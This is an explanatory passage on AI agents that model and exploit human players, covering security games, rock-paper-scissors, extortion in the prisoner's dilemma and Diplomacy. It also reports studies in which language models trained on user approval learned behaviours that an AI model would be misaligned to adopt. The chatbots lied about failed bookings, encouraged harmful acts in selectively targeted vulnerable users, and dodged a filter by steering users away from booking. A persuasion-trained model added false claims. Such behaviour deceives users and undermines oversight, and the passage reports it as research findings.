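A model trained on people doing a task under ordinary conditions can also become inaccurate when an adversary creates unusual ones. The trust-game model was trained on people who had received random repayments, so few of them are likely to have met a partner who was generous for several rounds and then returned nothing. Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks, with 3 to 10 units, partly to limit such errors. They also suggest adding new participants' choices against the adversary to the training data, retraining the model and repeating the process.

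### Attackers who make mistakes

Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built simpler models of people for use in security. Suppose airport police can guard only three of eight terminals at a time. They choose which three at random, according to fixed probabilities, and an attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities before picking a terminal. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting. ARMOR, a program that Los Angeles International Airport used for its patrols, computed such probabilities on the assumption that attackers are perfectly rational.

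Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, compared this assumption with several others. If a guard covers gate *i* with probability *x*ᵢ, and the attacker wins *R*ᵢ at an unguarded gate and loses points (a negative payoff *P*ᵢ) at a guarded one, attacking the gate is worth

$$U_i=x_iP_i+(1-x_i)R_i$$

on average. A perfectly rational attacker always picks the gate with the highest value. Under quantal response, people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of attacking gate *i* is

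$$q_i=\frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}}$$

where the sum runs over all the gates and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better options. At λ = 0 the attacker chooses completely at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. Yang and colleagues estimated λ as 0.55 from people's choices in 35 earlier games. With two gates worth 3 points and 1 point, this gives weights of about 5.2 and 1.7, so the attacker picks the better gate 75% of the time. At λ = 3 this would be 99.8%.

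The next table applies the formula to one of their games. It compares a defender who expects a perfectly rational attacker with one who expects quantal response at λ = 0.55. The defender's points are the average score when the attacker chooses that gate.

| Gate | Rational model: chance of a guard | Rational model: defender's points | Quantal model: chance of a guard | Quantal model: attacker's points | Quantal model: defender's points | Quantal model: predicted share of attacks |
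|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | −4.5 | 56% | −1.6 | −2.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 78% | +5.8 | 50% | +3.5 | +3.0 | 33% |
| 3 | 8% | −3.9 | 23% | −0.8 | −1.8 | 3% |
| 4 | 47% | +3.7 | 34% | +3.2 | +2.4 | 29% |
| 5 | 64% | +2.0 | 63% | +1.2 | +1.8 | 9% |
| 6 | 0% | −6.0 | 19% | −1.1 | −3.5 | 3% |
| 7 | 60% | +1.6 | 55% | +1.8 | +1.3 | 13% |
| 8 | 0% | −1.0 | 0% | +1.0 | −1.0 | 8% |

The first defender makes every gate worth almost exactly 1 point to the attacker. The theory assumes that an attacker who values the gates equally will pick the one that is best for the defender. Here that is gate 2, where the defender would average +5.8. A quantal attacker would instead choose all eight gates about equally often, and the defender would average −0.3.

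The second defender leaves gates 2 and 4 more tempting than the others because an attack there does the defender little harm. Against a quantal attacker, this defender averages +1.7. A perfectly rational attacker would attack gate 2, and this defender would score +3.0, so planning for mistakes lowers the defender's score by 2.8 points if the attacker never makes any.

Yang and colleagues tested the strategies in an online game called "The Guards and the Treasure", with at least 80 people for each strategy in each of seven sets of payoffs. Participants saw the guards' probabilities and the points at stake, then chose a gate. In six of the seven sets, including the one in the table, the quantal defenders did significantly better than the defender who assumed perfect rationality. In all seven, they also beat a defender who prepared for the worst possible choice of gate.

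These games are small enough to solve, so the experiment compared the quantal defenders with an equilibrium strategy, which is difficult to do in full-sized poker. The defender that assumes perfect rationality plays an equilibrium of the game, and it earned less than the quantal defenders did from the same population of people. The quantal defenders had no information about individuals, and the quantal model predicted individual choices no better than the assumption of perfect rationality did. About 67% of people chose a different gate from the one that either model rated most likely. But the quantal model was much better at predicting how often people as a group chose each gate.

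The participants didn't find out how any of their attacks had gone until the end, so they had no chance to adapt. A real attacker who fails at a tempting gate might avoid it next time.

### A defender without a model

Members of the same group had already found, in 2012, that a defender can do at least as well without modelling people at all. Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, introduced a method called MATCH. It assumes that the attacker will probably pick the best gate, but limits the damage if the attacker picks another gate *i*:

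$$U^d_{\text{best}}-U^d_i\le\beta\,(U^a_{\text{best}}-U^a_i)$$

*d* is the defender's average points and *a* is the attacker's. With β = 1, the defender can't lose more points from an attacker's mistake than the attacker does. The first defender in the table breaks this rule, because an attacker who picks gate 6 instead of gate 2 loses no points while the defender loses 11.8.

The study covered 104 sets of payoffs and had 363 participants. MATCH did significantly better than the quantal defender in 44 sets and significantly worse in 6, with no significant difference in the other 54. Pita and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, without tuning it.

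They also checked how well the quantal model had predicted people's choices in the 100 sets they had newly selected. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of them. In the 17 where the model might have been right, the quantal defender won only 3 times. The researchers then estimated λ again for 15 of the sets that MATCH had won, using people's actual choices. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value that fits one game may not fit another. With the new values, MATCH still won 8 of the 15 and drew the rest. (Choosing sets that MATCH had already won may have favoured it somewhat.)

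A defender with a poor model of people can therefore beat equilibrium play, but usually does no better than one using a cautious strategy that needs no data about people. One likely reason is that these games are not zero-sum, so an attacker's mistakes can hurt the defender. The quantal defenders may have made much of their gain over equilibrium play by protecting themselves against mistakes, as MATCH also does, rather than by profiting from them.

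In *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013) kept the quantal formula but replaced the attacker's average points with a weighted sum of the reward, the penalty and the probability that the target was guarded. They estimated the weights from people's choices. They found that, with enough data, the new defender outperformed MATCH in a larger game. Against security intelligence experts, who were more rational than the online workers, it still did better than a defender that assumed perfect rationality, but its advantage over MATCH was more limited.

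Enough data to model attackers may not be available outside the laboratory. In *Beware the Soothsayer*, a study of how to intercept smuggled goods such as drugs and ivory, Ford, Nguyen and colleagues describe the large datasets behind earlier models of attackers as unrealistic in practice. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) addresses the same problem for defences that deceive attackers of computer-controlled physical systems. It examines whether planning for an error-prone attacker still helps when the defender has misjudged how rational the attacker is.

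### Steering a simulated learner

The security models treat each attack as a separate choice. In a repeated game people also learn from earlier rounds, and an agent that knows how they learn can plan several rounds ahead. One widely used model of this learning is experience-weighted attraction, which the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced in 1999. In a simplified form, it gives each action *b* a score that changes after every round:

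$$Z_{\text{new}}(b)=(1-\alpha)\,Z_{\text{old}}(b)+\eta\,w(b)\,u(b)$$

Here *u*(*b*) is what the action earned or would have earned, α is how quickly the person forgets, and η is how much the latest round counts. The weight *w*(*b*) is 1 for the action the person took and smaller for the others, because people tend to learn less from actions they didn't take. The person then chooses using the quantal response formula, with these scores in place of average points.

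An agent that knows these settings can calculate the scores from the game's history and use them to predict the person's next move. It can also calculate how its own move will change the scores, so it may accept a worse result now to set up a better one later, as the selfish adversary in the trust game learned to do.

In a simulated zero-sum game like matching pennies, where two optimal players would each average zero, a planning agent of this kind averaged about 0.36 points a round against such a learner. It averaged about 0.25 when it had to work out which of two possible settings the learner had. This meets the definition of targeted exploitation, but the agent was exploiting a formula, and no people took part. The second test was also easier than a realistic one because one of the two settings was exactly right. A real person may not match either setting, or may notice the pattern and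 stop learning in the way the model assumes.

Steering a learner can also benefit the learner. In a simulated game where the players' interests mostly aligned, the planning agent raised the learner's average payoff as well as its own.

### Language models trained to please simulated users

In these studies, the agent chose payouts, guards or moves. A language model can also influence people with what it writes, and developers can use other language models to simulate its readers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small chatbots on approval from simulated users. In each cycle, a chatbot talked to thousands of these users, who rated its answers. The researchers then trained it to give more answers like those rated especially well and fewer like those rated especially badly.

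Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to behave safely, in four kinds of conversation:

- **Booking.** The chatbot tries to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user can't see this. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Therapy.** The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. The chatbot learned to encourage this.
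- **Advice.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** The user's question reveals a political opinion. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

In these experiments all users were "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues considered this especially unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users gameable. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, giving everyone else appropriate advice. This resembles opponent modelling in poker, except that the chatbot used a short description of each user instead of hundreds of hands.

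The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

No real users took part. Williams and colleagues explain that repeatedly training a chatbot on real people's ratings would be very expensive and could be unethical in these settings. They instead cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and programming questions.

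The researchers chose the simulated users' weaknesses, so the experiments show that training can find such weaknesses, but not how common they are in real people. Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate for most people, as long as a small minority really do reward harmful answers. That is a fair point about the 2% result, but the argument also requires real members of that minority to reveal themselves in conversation in ways the chatbot can recognise, which the researchers didn't test.

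### Selling to simulated customers and real ones

El and Zou (2025) tested real people in *Moloch's Bargain*, but on only one task. They trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts, and instructed them to stay faithful to the facts provided. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played all the readers, using a short biography for each.

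In one method, the researchers trained the model to write more like the version most readers preferred. In the other, they also trained it to predict what the readers had thought of both versions.

The improvements were modest. After the second kind of training, simulated customers preferred the Llama model's pitches to those of its untrained version 55.9% of the time. The Qwen model's social media posts improved the most, winning 57.5% of comparisons.

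The models also made more false or inflammatory statements in most cases. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, although the product information didn't mention the material. The share of the Qwen model's social media posts that added figures missing from the original article rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The Llama model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, so models that got better at winning readers over didn't always add more of these figures.

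In the test with people, 38 participants compared pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models for 49 products. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. El and Zou report a p-value of about 0.0002, but their calculation treats every choice as independent. The evidence is weaker than that because each participant judged about 25 products and 19 people judged each product.

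The result still supports transfer, since a model that practised only on simulated customers became somewhat better at appealing to real ones. But it doesn't show that deception helped. The researchers' automatic check flagged only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches as misleading, which would be one or two of the 49, so people must have preferred most of the winning pitches for some other reason, perhaps their style.

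El and Zou also repeated the training with simulated readers described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of a biography. The models became about as persuasive as before, or more so. Misleading sales claims and populist language still increased by nearly a fifth on average, but invented figures in campaign speeches, which had risen by about 25% with the first audience, didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Small changes to the simulated audience can affect which tactics a model learns, even when its success rate is similar. El and Zou point out that real readers may know when a claim is false and hold it against the writer, so training on their reactions might discourage some of these tactics.

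## How people react when a program exploits them

The frozen copy of KataGo and the scripted poker players kept the same habits however often they lost. A person may notice the losses and play differently, or may retaliate even when doing so costs money. Experiments with a few very simple games have tested how often people do either.

### Predicting the next throw

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a relay machine that played matching pennies against their colleagues. Each side secretly chooses heads or tails, and the machine wins if the choices match. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random breaks even on average against anyone.

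*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how Shannon's machine predicted a person's next choice. The machine distinguished eight situations, based on whether the person had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched sides between them. For each situation, it recorded whether the person had then switched or repeated their choice the last two times it arose. If they had done the same thing both times, the machine predicted they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

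Newer programs keep longer records. *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that combines several tallies of a person's throws. The simplest counts what the person throws after rock, after paper and after scissors, and the others do the same for sequences of two or more throws. If someone has followed rock and then paper with scissors nine times out of twelve, the two-throw tally predicts scissors, and the program throws rock. Before each round, the program picks the tally that has done best over the last few rounds, so it can adapt when the person's habits change.

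The program played 300 rounds against each of 52 students, who knew that their opponent was an AI and earned money for their points. It beat more than 95% of them. On average it won about 37 more rounds than it lost, a margin of about 0.12 points a round. Equilibrium play would have averaged zero, so the whole margin came from targeted exploitation. Against one student, the program won 198 rounds and lost 47. The tally length that worked best varied a lot from student to student, which suggests that people don't all share one pattern.

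A larger experiment found a smaller effect. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) matched online volunteers with a program that learned after every round and predicted their next throw from both players' last two. The 298 people whose games they analysed lost by an average of 15.4 rounds in 300. The standard deviation was 28 rounds, so nearly three in ten people probably finished ahead. The researchers excluded volunteers who seemed inattentive, including very fast players, who did noticeably worse.

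Arai and colleagues argue that people defend themselves by abruptly changing the rule they follow, for example from repeating a winning throw to switching after a win. They found that players' results recovered sharply around such changes, when what the program had most recently learned no longer applied. It isn't possible to tell from the throws alone whether the players changed rules on purpose.

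### Which patterns people notice

In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, Brockbank and Vul (2021) studied which habits people can break in their own play. They had 192 students play 300 rounds each against one of eight programs, without telling them anything about the opponent. Each program looked for one kind of pattern in the student's throws and played to beat the most likely next throw. Programs that looked for more complex patterns had to keep more counts.

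| Counts kept | Example of what the program tracks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Whether the student repeats their last throw, moves to the one that beats it or moves to the one that loses to it | Students beat both programs, and 39 of 47 finished ahead |
| 9 | The same three moves, counted separately after a win, a loss and a tie | Two programs roughly broke even and one lost |
| 27 | What the student throws after each sequence of two throws | All three programs won, and 38 of the 46 students who faced the two strongest finished behind |

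The students did better against the simplest programs than random throws would have done, so they must have exploited the programs in turn. A program that always responds to a player's most common habit is itself predictable. Against the most complex programs, most students were still being exploited after 300 rounds.

Brockbank and Vul's later paper, *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024), adds an experiment in which the programs had habits that people could exploit. Each of seven programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time. Students won 59% to 67% of rounds against the simplest patterns, such as usually throwing whatever would beat the program's own last throw. They won only about 40% when the program's next move depended on the result of the previous round, and 34%, no better than chance, against the most complex pattern.

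In *Understanding human limits in pattern recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) investigated why people fail against some programs, using an agent based on a language model that proposes and tests hypotheses about its opponent. The agent succeeded and failed against much the same programs as people had. When the researchers described each program's strategy to it in words, it won more than 80% of rounds against six of the seven, which suggests that its main difficulty was thinking of the right hypothesis. If the same is true of people, a short explanation could enable them to stop an exploit they had not worked out in hundreds of losing rounds, much as novices can learn a defence against the cyclic attack in Go.

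### How extortion works

Someone who keeps losing at rock-paper-scissors can only try to play better. In the prisoner's dilemma, a general-sum game, a losing player can also give up points to lower the other player's score. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but in a repeated game, players can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds.

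In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies for the repeated game, which they called zero-determinant strategies, that fix a linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortionate one gives its user the larger share of what the players earn above 1 point a round, the score when both always defect. The table shows an extortionate strategy that several experiments have used. "Gain" means points above 1, and the change column shows the program's chance of cooperating in the next round minus its move in this one, with cooperation counted as 1 and defection as 0.

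| Who cooperates this round | Program's points | Person's points | Program's chance of cooperating next | Change in program's cooperation | Program's gain minus 3 × person's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 | 9/13 | −4/13 | −4 |
| Only the program | 0 | 5 | 0 | −13/13 | −13 |
| Only the person | 5 | 0 | 7/13 | +7/13 | +7 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over a long game, the changes must average out to zero, because the program's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Every number in the last column is 13 times the change next to it, so the last column averages zero too. This gives

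$$\bar u_{\text{program}}-1=3\,(\bar u_{\text{person}}-1)$$

where the bars mark average points per round. The person's choices affect how often each row occurs, but they can't break this relation.

A person who always cooperates will see only the first and third rows. The changes cancel only if these rows occur in a ratio of 7 to 4, so the program cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. The program averages 3.73 points and the person 1.91, which are gains of 2.73 and 0.91. The person can't average more than this against the program, and the program earns more than the 3 points per round it would get from constant mutual cooperation.

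The strategy relies on the person learning to act in their own financial interest, whereas most of the exploiters described so far work best on someone who never learns. It doesn't need a model of the person or depend on their mistakes.

### When extortion paid

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested this on 60 first-year students in Germany. Each student played 60 rounds against a program without being told it was a program. Some programs used the strategy above or a milder form of extortion. Others used generous strategies, which never earn more than the other player on average and bear most of the loss when cooperation fails. Against any of these programs, students would have earned the most by always cooperating.

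The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but less than the generous programs. The strongly extortionate program averaged 19.2 euro cents a round, and its opponents averaged about 13. The strongly generous program averaged 23.7 cents, and its opponents about 28. Students cooperated in 34% of rounds with extortionate programs and 68% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated.

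Against strong extortion, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues interpret this refusal to cooperate as punishment, and more than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions. But people may not need to recognise extortion to resist it. The students cooperated 81% of the time after the other side had cooperated and 22% of the time after it had defected. Anyone who responds this way will cooperate less with an extortioner because it defects often.

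In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with 256 students in China, using the strong versions of both strategies. They varied the number of rounds and whether students knew they were playing a computer program. The game ended at random after round 60 or 500, and students had pen and paper to track the scores.

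| Minimum rounds | Students knew it was a program | Extortion compared with generosity | Students' cooperation with the extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Earned less | No clear trend |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 500 | No | Earned less | Fell |
| 500 | Yes | Earned more (2.94 points against 2.26) | Rose |

In the long game against a known program, cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortioner averaged 3.13 points a round, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. By the formula above, its opponents earned about 1.65 points a round over the whole game, compared with about 2.75 for those facing the generous program.

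Students who didn't know that the extortioner was a program cooperated less and less over time, so extra time alone made the extortioner do worse. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine and need many rounds to discover that cooperating benefits them. Students who knew they were playing a program may also have decided that punishing it wouldn't change its behavior. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

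### People exploiting cooperative programs

People who care less about fairness towards a machine may also take advantage of it. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played either another person or an AI agent that behaved as people do. The first four used well-known games, each played only once. In their version of the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing.

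| Game | Does defecting pay if the other cooperates? | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | Yes | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Yes | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both | Yes | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | No | 86% | 80% (not a significant difference) |

In the trust game, 79% of second players had expected a person to cooperate and 83% had expected an AI to, so distrust of the AI doesn't explain why people defected. They reported guilt about exploiting people but not about exploiting AI agents. The gap in cooperation between human and AI partners was clear only where defecting against a cooperative partner earned more, which suggests that people were pursuing their own gain rather than trying to beat the machine.

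Self-interest could also explain why students gave in to an extortioner they knew was a program, since they could earn the most by cooperating. But Karpus and colleagues cite earlier experiments with repeated games in which algorithms could get people to cooperate only as long as people thought they were playing another person. Self-interest explains those results less well, because people can gain by cooperating in repeated games too.

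An agent trained on records of games between people could badly mispredict how people will treat it. An agent that moves first in the trust game and lets the other player decide would average about 53 points if people treated it like a person. At the rate people repaid an AI, it would average about 24, less than the 30 it would get by ending the game.

### When exploitation lasts

Exploitation that people would notice and resist works best in short encounters or at the end of longer ones, as in the last round of the repeated trust game. In a long match, people can also look for the exploiter's weaknesses, as the professionals did with Libratus while it repaired itself overnight. Extortion is an exception because it worked only after people had hundreds of rounds to learn that resisting lowered their own payoffs.

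In rock-paper-scissors, long matches don't help people much if the program's pattern is too complex for them to spot, and they can punish the program only by winning more rounds. In general-sum games they can refuse to cooperate, and experiments between people suggest that this often makes extortion unprofitable. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortionate players earned less from the game than generous ones, and came out ahead only with a 10-euro bonus. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeded only where it was part of a Nash equilibrium, so that the other player couldn't gain by resisting. Otherwise, attempts at extortion made cooperation collapse.

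Extortion can also earn more when the other player is easy to replace. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* gave one player in each group a stronger position. In the version where this player could replace a partner, those who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't. Extortion should be less profitable when the person being extorted can leave, as a customer or negotiator usually can. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out that their students could have avoided extortion only by quitting the game, which the experiment didn't allow.

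## Diplomacy without talk: self-play alone and self-play anchored to human play

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe before the First World War, so a person can refuse to cooperate with an exploiter and can also join others against it. In the "no-press" version, players can communicate only through their moves.

### The rules and the many equilibria

Each player controls one power, such as France or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player with more centres can build more armies and fleets, and anyone who controls 18 centres wins outright. The game uses no dice. On each turn, all players write an order for each of their units and then reveal the orders at the same time.

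All units are equally strong, so players make progress by having one unit support another. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, give an example. France orders an army from Paris into Burgundy, Germany orders one there from Munich, and the two armies block each other. If a French army in Marseille supports the move from Paris, France has two units against one and takes Burgundy. But if Italy attacks Marseille, the army there can no longer give support, and France and Germany block each other again. Germany therefore needs Italy's help to keep France out.

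If the game ends in a draw, researchers usually divide one point among the players in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. Four survivors with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres would get 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. The seven players' scores add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, or 14.3%. But any two players can both gain by attacking a third, so their interests partly coincide, as in negotiation.

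It matters a lot which equilibrium self-play finds in Diplomacy, unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, where any equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game. Suppose two players can attack a third in the north or in the south, and the attack succeeds only if both choose the same region. Success is worth 1 point to each in the north and 1.5 in the south. Both choosing the north is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing the south, because neither player gains by switching alone. Self-play might well settle on the south. If people choose the north 80% of the time, an agent that always chooses the south averages 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points with them, while one that always chooses the north averages 0.8.

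Six-player poker has no such guarantee either, yet Pluribus did well at it without human data. Anthony and colleagues point out that poker forbids collusion and that players often fold until only two remain, so the other players matter less than they do in Diplomacy.

### DORA, trained without human games

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. One neural network proposes plausible sets of orders for every player, and another estimates how good the resulting positions are. DORA uses regrets, much as the poker programs do, to compute an approximate equilibrium among the proposals, and both networks then learn from the result.

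The researchers first tested this method on a popular two-player version, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top players of this version, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. It averaged 87% of the points, or 78% after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, DORA was superhuman but still exploitable. An agent trained only to beat it won 90.5% of their games, and 85.8% when DORA searched for additional orders during play.

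In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues compared DORA with agents built from records of human games. One of these was SearchBot, which Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, somewhat below break-even, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. Among six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that imitates people, DORA scored 22.8%, less than half of SearchBot's score.

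DORA evidently plays well among agents that play the way it does. Even a second DORA, trained the same way from a different random start, had a different style. When one of the two played against six copies of the other, it scored between 3% and 8%.

An agent that starts self-play from a model of human play can still drift away from human habits as it trains. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), which introduced DipNet, compared the imitation program with a version trained further by self-play. The self-play version gave a slightly larger share of its support orders to other players' units, 9.1% against 7.4%. But only 5.3% of those supports were effective, compared with 10.2% for the imitation program.

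In the later paper *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) compare the problem to learning a language. Agents that invented a way of communicating would almost certainly not end up with English, however long they trained.

### Experts against six copies of a bot

SearchBot starts from a "blueprint", a human-imitation policy trained on 46,148 online games. On each turn, it uses the blueprint to find each player's most likely orders, then computes an approximate equilibrium among them, assuming that everyone will follow the blueprint on later turns. In 116 anonymous games on the website webDiplomacy, SearchBot averaged a score of 26.6% and ranked 17th of 901 players.

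Gray and colleagues pointed out that people might do better once they had adapted to the bot, so the researchers invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses. In each game, one of them played against six copies of the same bot. They played 35 games against DipNet, then 35 against the blueprint, then 35 against SearchBot. The researchers also trained programs to exploit the blueprint and, because SearchBot itself was too slow to train against, a fast imitation of SearchBot.

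| Bot | How it chooses orders | Experts' average score | Trained attacker's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | Imitates people | 39.1% | not tested |
| Blueprint | Imitates people more accurately | 22.5% | at least 54% |
| SearchBot | Computes an equilibrium among likely human orders | 5.7% | at least 42%, against the imitation |

The experts could exploit both bots that only imitated people, but lost badly to SearchBot. Against it, they scored 40% as France and nothing as any of the other six powers. Each figure comes from only five games.

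The low score also doesn't prove that SearchBot had few weaknesses, because someone playing six copies of one agent is an outsider among players who share the same habits, much like the SearchBot that scored 1.1% among six DORAs. The trained attacker, which could practise far longer than the experts, learned to profit from the imitation of SearchBot. Gray and colleagues say SearchBot itself is almost certainly much harder to exploit than this weaker copy.

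They also built BRBot, which looks for the best response to the blueprint instead of an equilibrium. Against six blueprints, BRBot scored 69.3%, compared with SearchBot's 52.7%. But one BRBot among six SearchBots scored only 11.1%, because it was profiting from mistakes that the blueprint made and SearchBot made less often.

### How piKL keeps a strong agent close to human play

People probably don't make all of the blueprint's mistakes either. In chess, Go and Diplomacy, imitation policies tend to play worse than the people they copy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that adding a little search to such policies made them stronger and better at predicting human moves in chess and Go. Pure imitation seems to miss some of the planning that people do.

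Jacob and colleagues developed a method called piKL for games like Diplomacy. It gives each player a modified goal:

$$\text{utility}=\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;\lambda\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

π(*a*) is the probability that the player chooses action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the average reward for that action. τ(*a*) is the probability that the human-imitation policy gives it. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as the two move apart. The number λ sets the price of departing from human play.

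At the best compromise, the player can't gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. This means that *Q*(*a*) − λ ln(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) has to be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 80% of the time and the second 20%, so τ = (0.8, 0.2). The first action earns 0 and the second earns 1, so *Q* = (0, 1). At λ = 1, the first action has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2 × *e* ≈ 0.54, so the player chooses the second about 40% of the time. This falls to about 22% at λ = 10, almost the human rate, and rises to about 93% at λ = 0.25.

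At λ = 1, the best compromise is to choose the second action 40% of the time, which earns 0.40 with a penalty of 0.11, for a utility of about 0.30. Copying people exactly earns 0.20 with no penalty, for a utility of 0.20. Always choosing the second action earns 1 with a penalty of 1.61, for a utility of −0.61.

If the imitation policy gives every action the same probability, piKL's formula becomes the quantal response formula from the security games, except that λ has the opposite effect. A high λ in piKL keeps the agent close to the imitation policy, while a high λ in quantal response means the player picks the better options more reliably.

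In Diplomacy, the reward for an action depends on what the other six players do. piKL therefore simulates all seven players choosing orders, updates each player's average rewards and repeats this many times. With λ = 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation policy, and scored 1.4 times as much as that policy when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, the agent scored slightly higher than search without the penalty and predicted human orders better. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

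Anchoring self-play to human behaviour may not require much human data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) trained simulated drivers with roughly 60 years of self-play and only 30 minutes of recorded human driving. Drivers trained with the human data waited for others to pass, whereas those trained without it could be aggressive and squeeze through narrow gaps. The human data also improved coordination with stand-ins for human drivers, but the study didn't measure coordination with real people.

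### Diplodocus and the best response to people

With piKL, an agent can attribute one λ to other players and use a different one to choose its own orders. Everybody plays close to an equilibrium if both are very low, and imitates people if both are very high. If the agent attributes a very high λ to the others and uses a very low one itself, it plays a best response to the imitation policy, as BRBot does.

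Bakhtin and colleagues designed their agent Diplodocus to play between these extremes. When Diplodocus plans a turn, it draws each player's λ at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, because people depart from the usual habits to different degrees. It then chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn. At λ = 0.1, an action that raises the expected score by one percentage point becomes only about 1.1 times as likely relative to the others. At 0.0001, Diplodocus almost always takes the action it estimates to be best. It therefore assumes that many players stay close to human habits while it moves further from them. The researchers also used this method during self-play, so Diplodocus learned to value positions according to how people would continue from them.

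In the two-region example, an agent that expects its ally to keep to human habits will choose the north and average 0.8 points, which also benefits the ally. But suppose the neighbour is an enemy who guards the north 80% of the time and the south 20%. The agent wins 1 point by attacking the unguarded region and loses 1 by attacking the guarded one. At equilibrium, both sides choose each region half the time and average zero. If the agent instead attacks the south every time, it averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points at the enemy's expense, which is targeted exploitation. The same method can therefore produce coordination or exploitation, depending on the situation.

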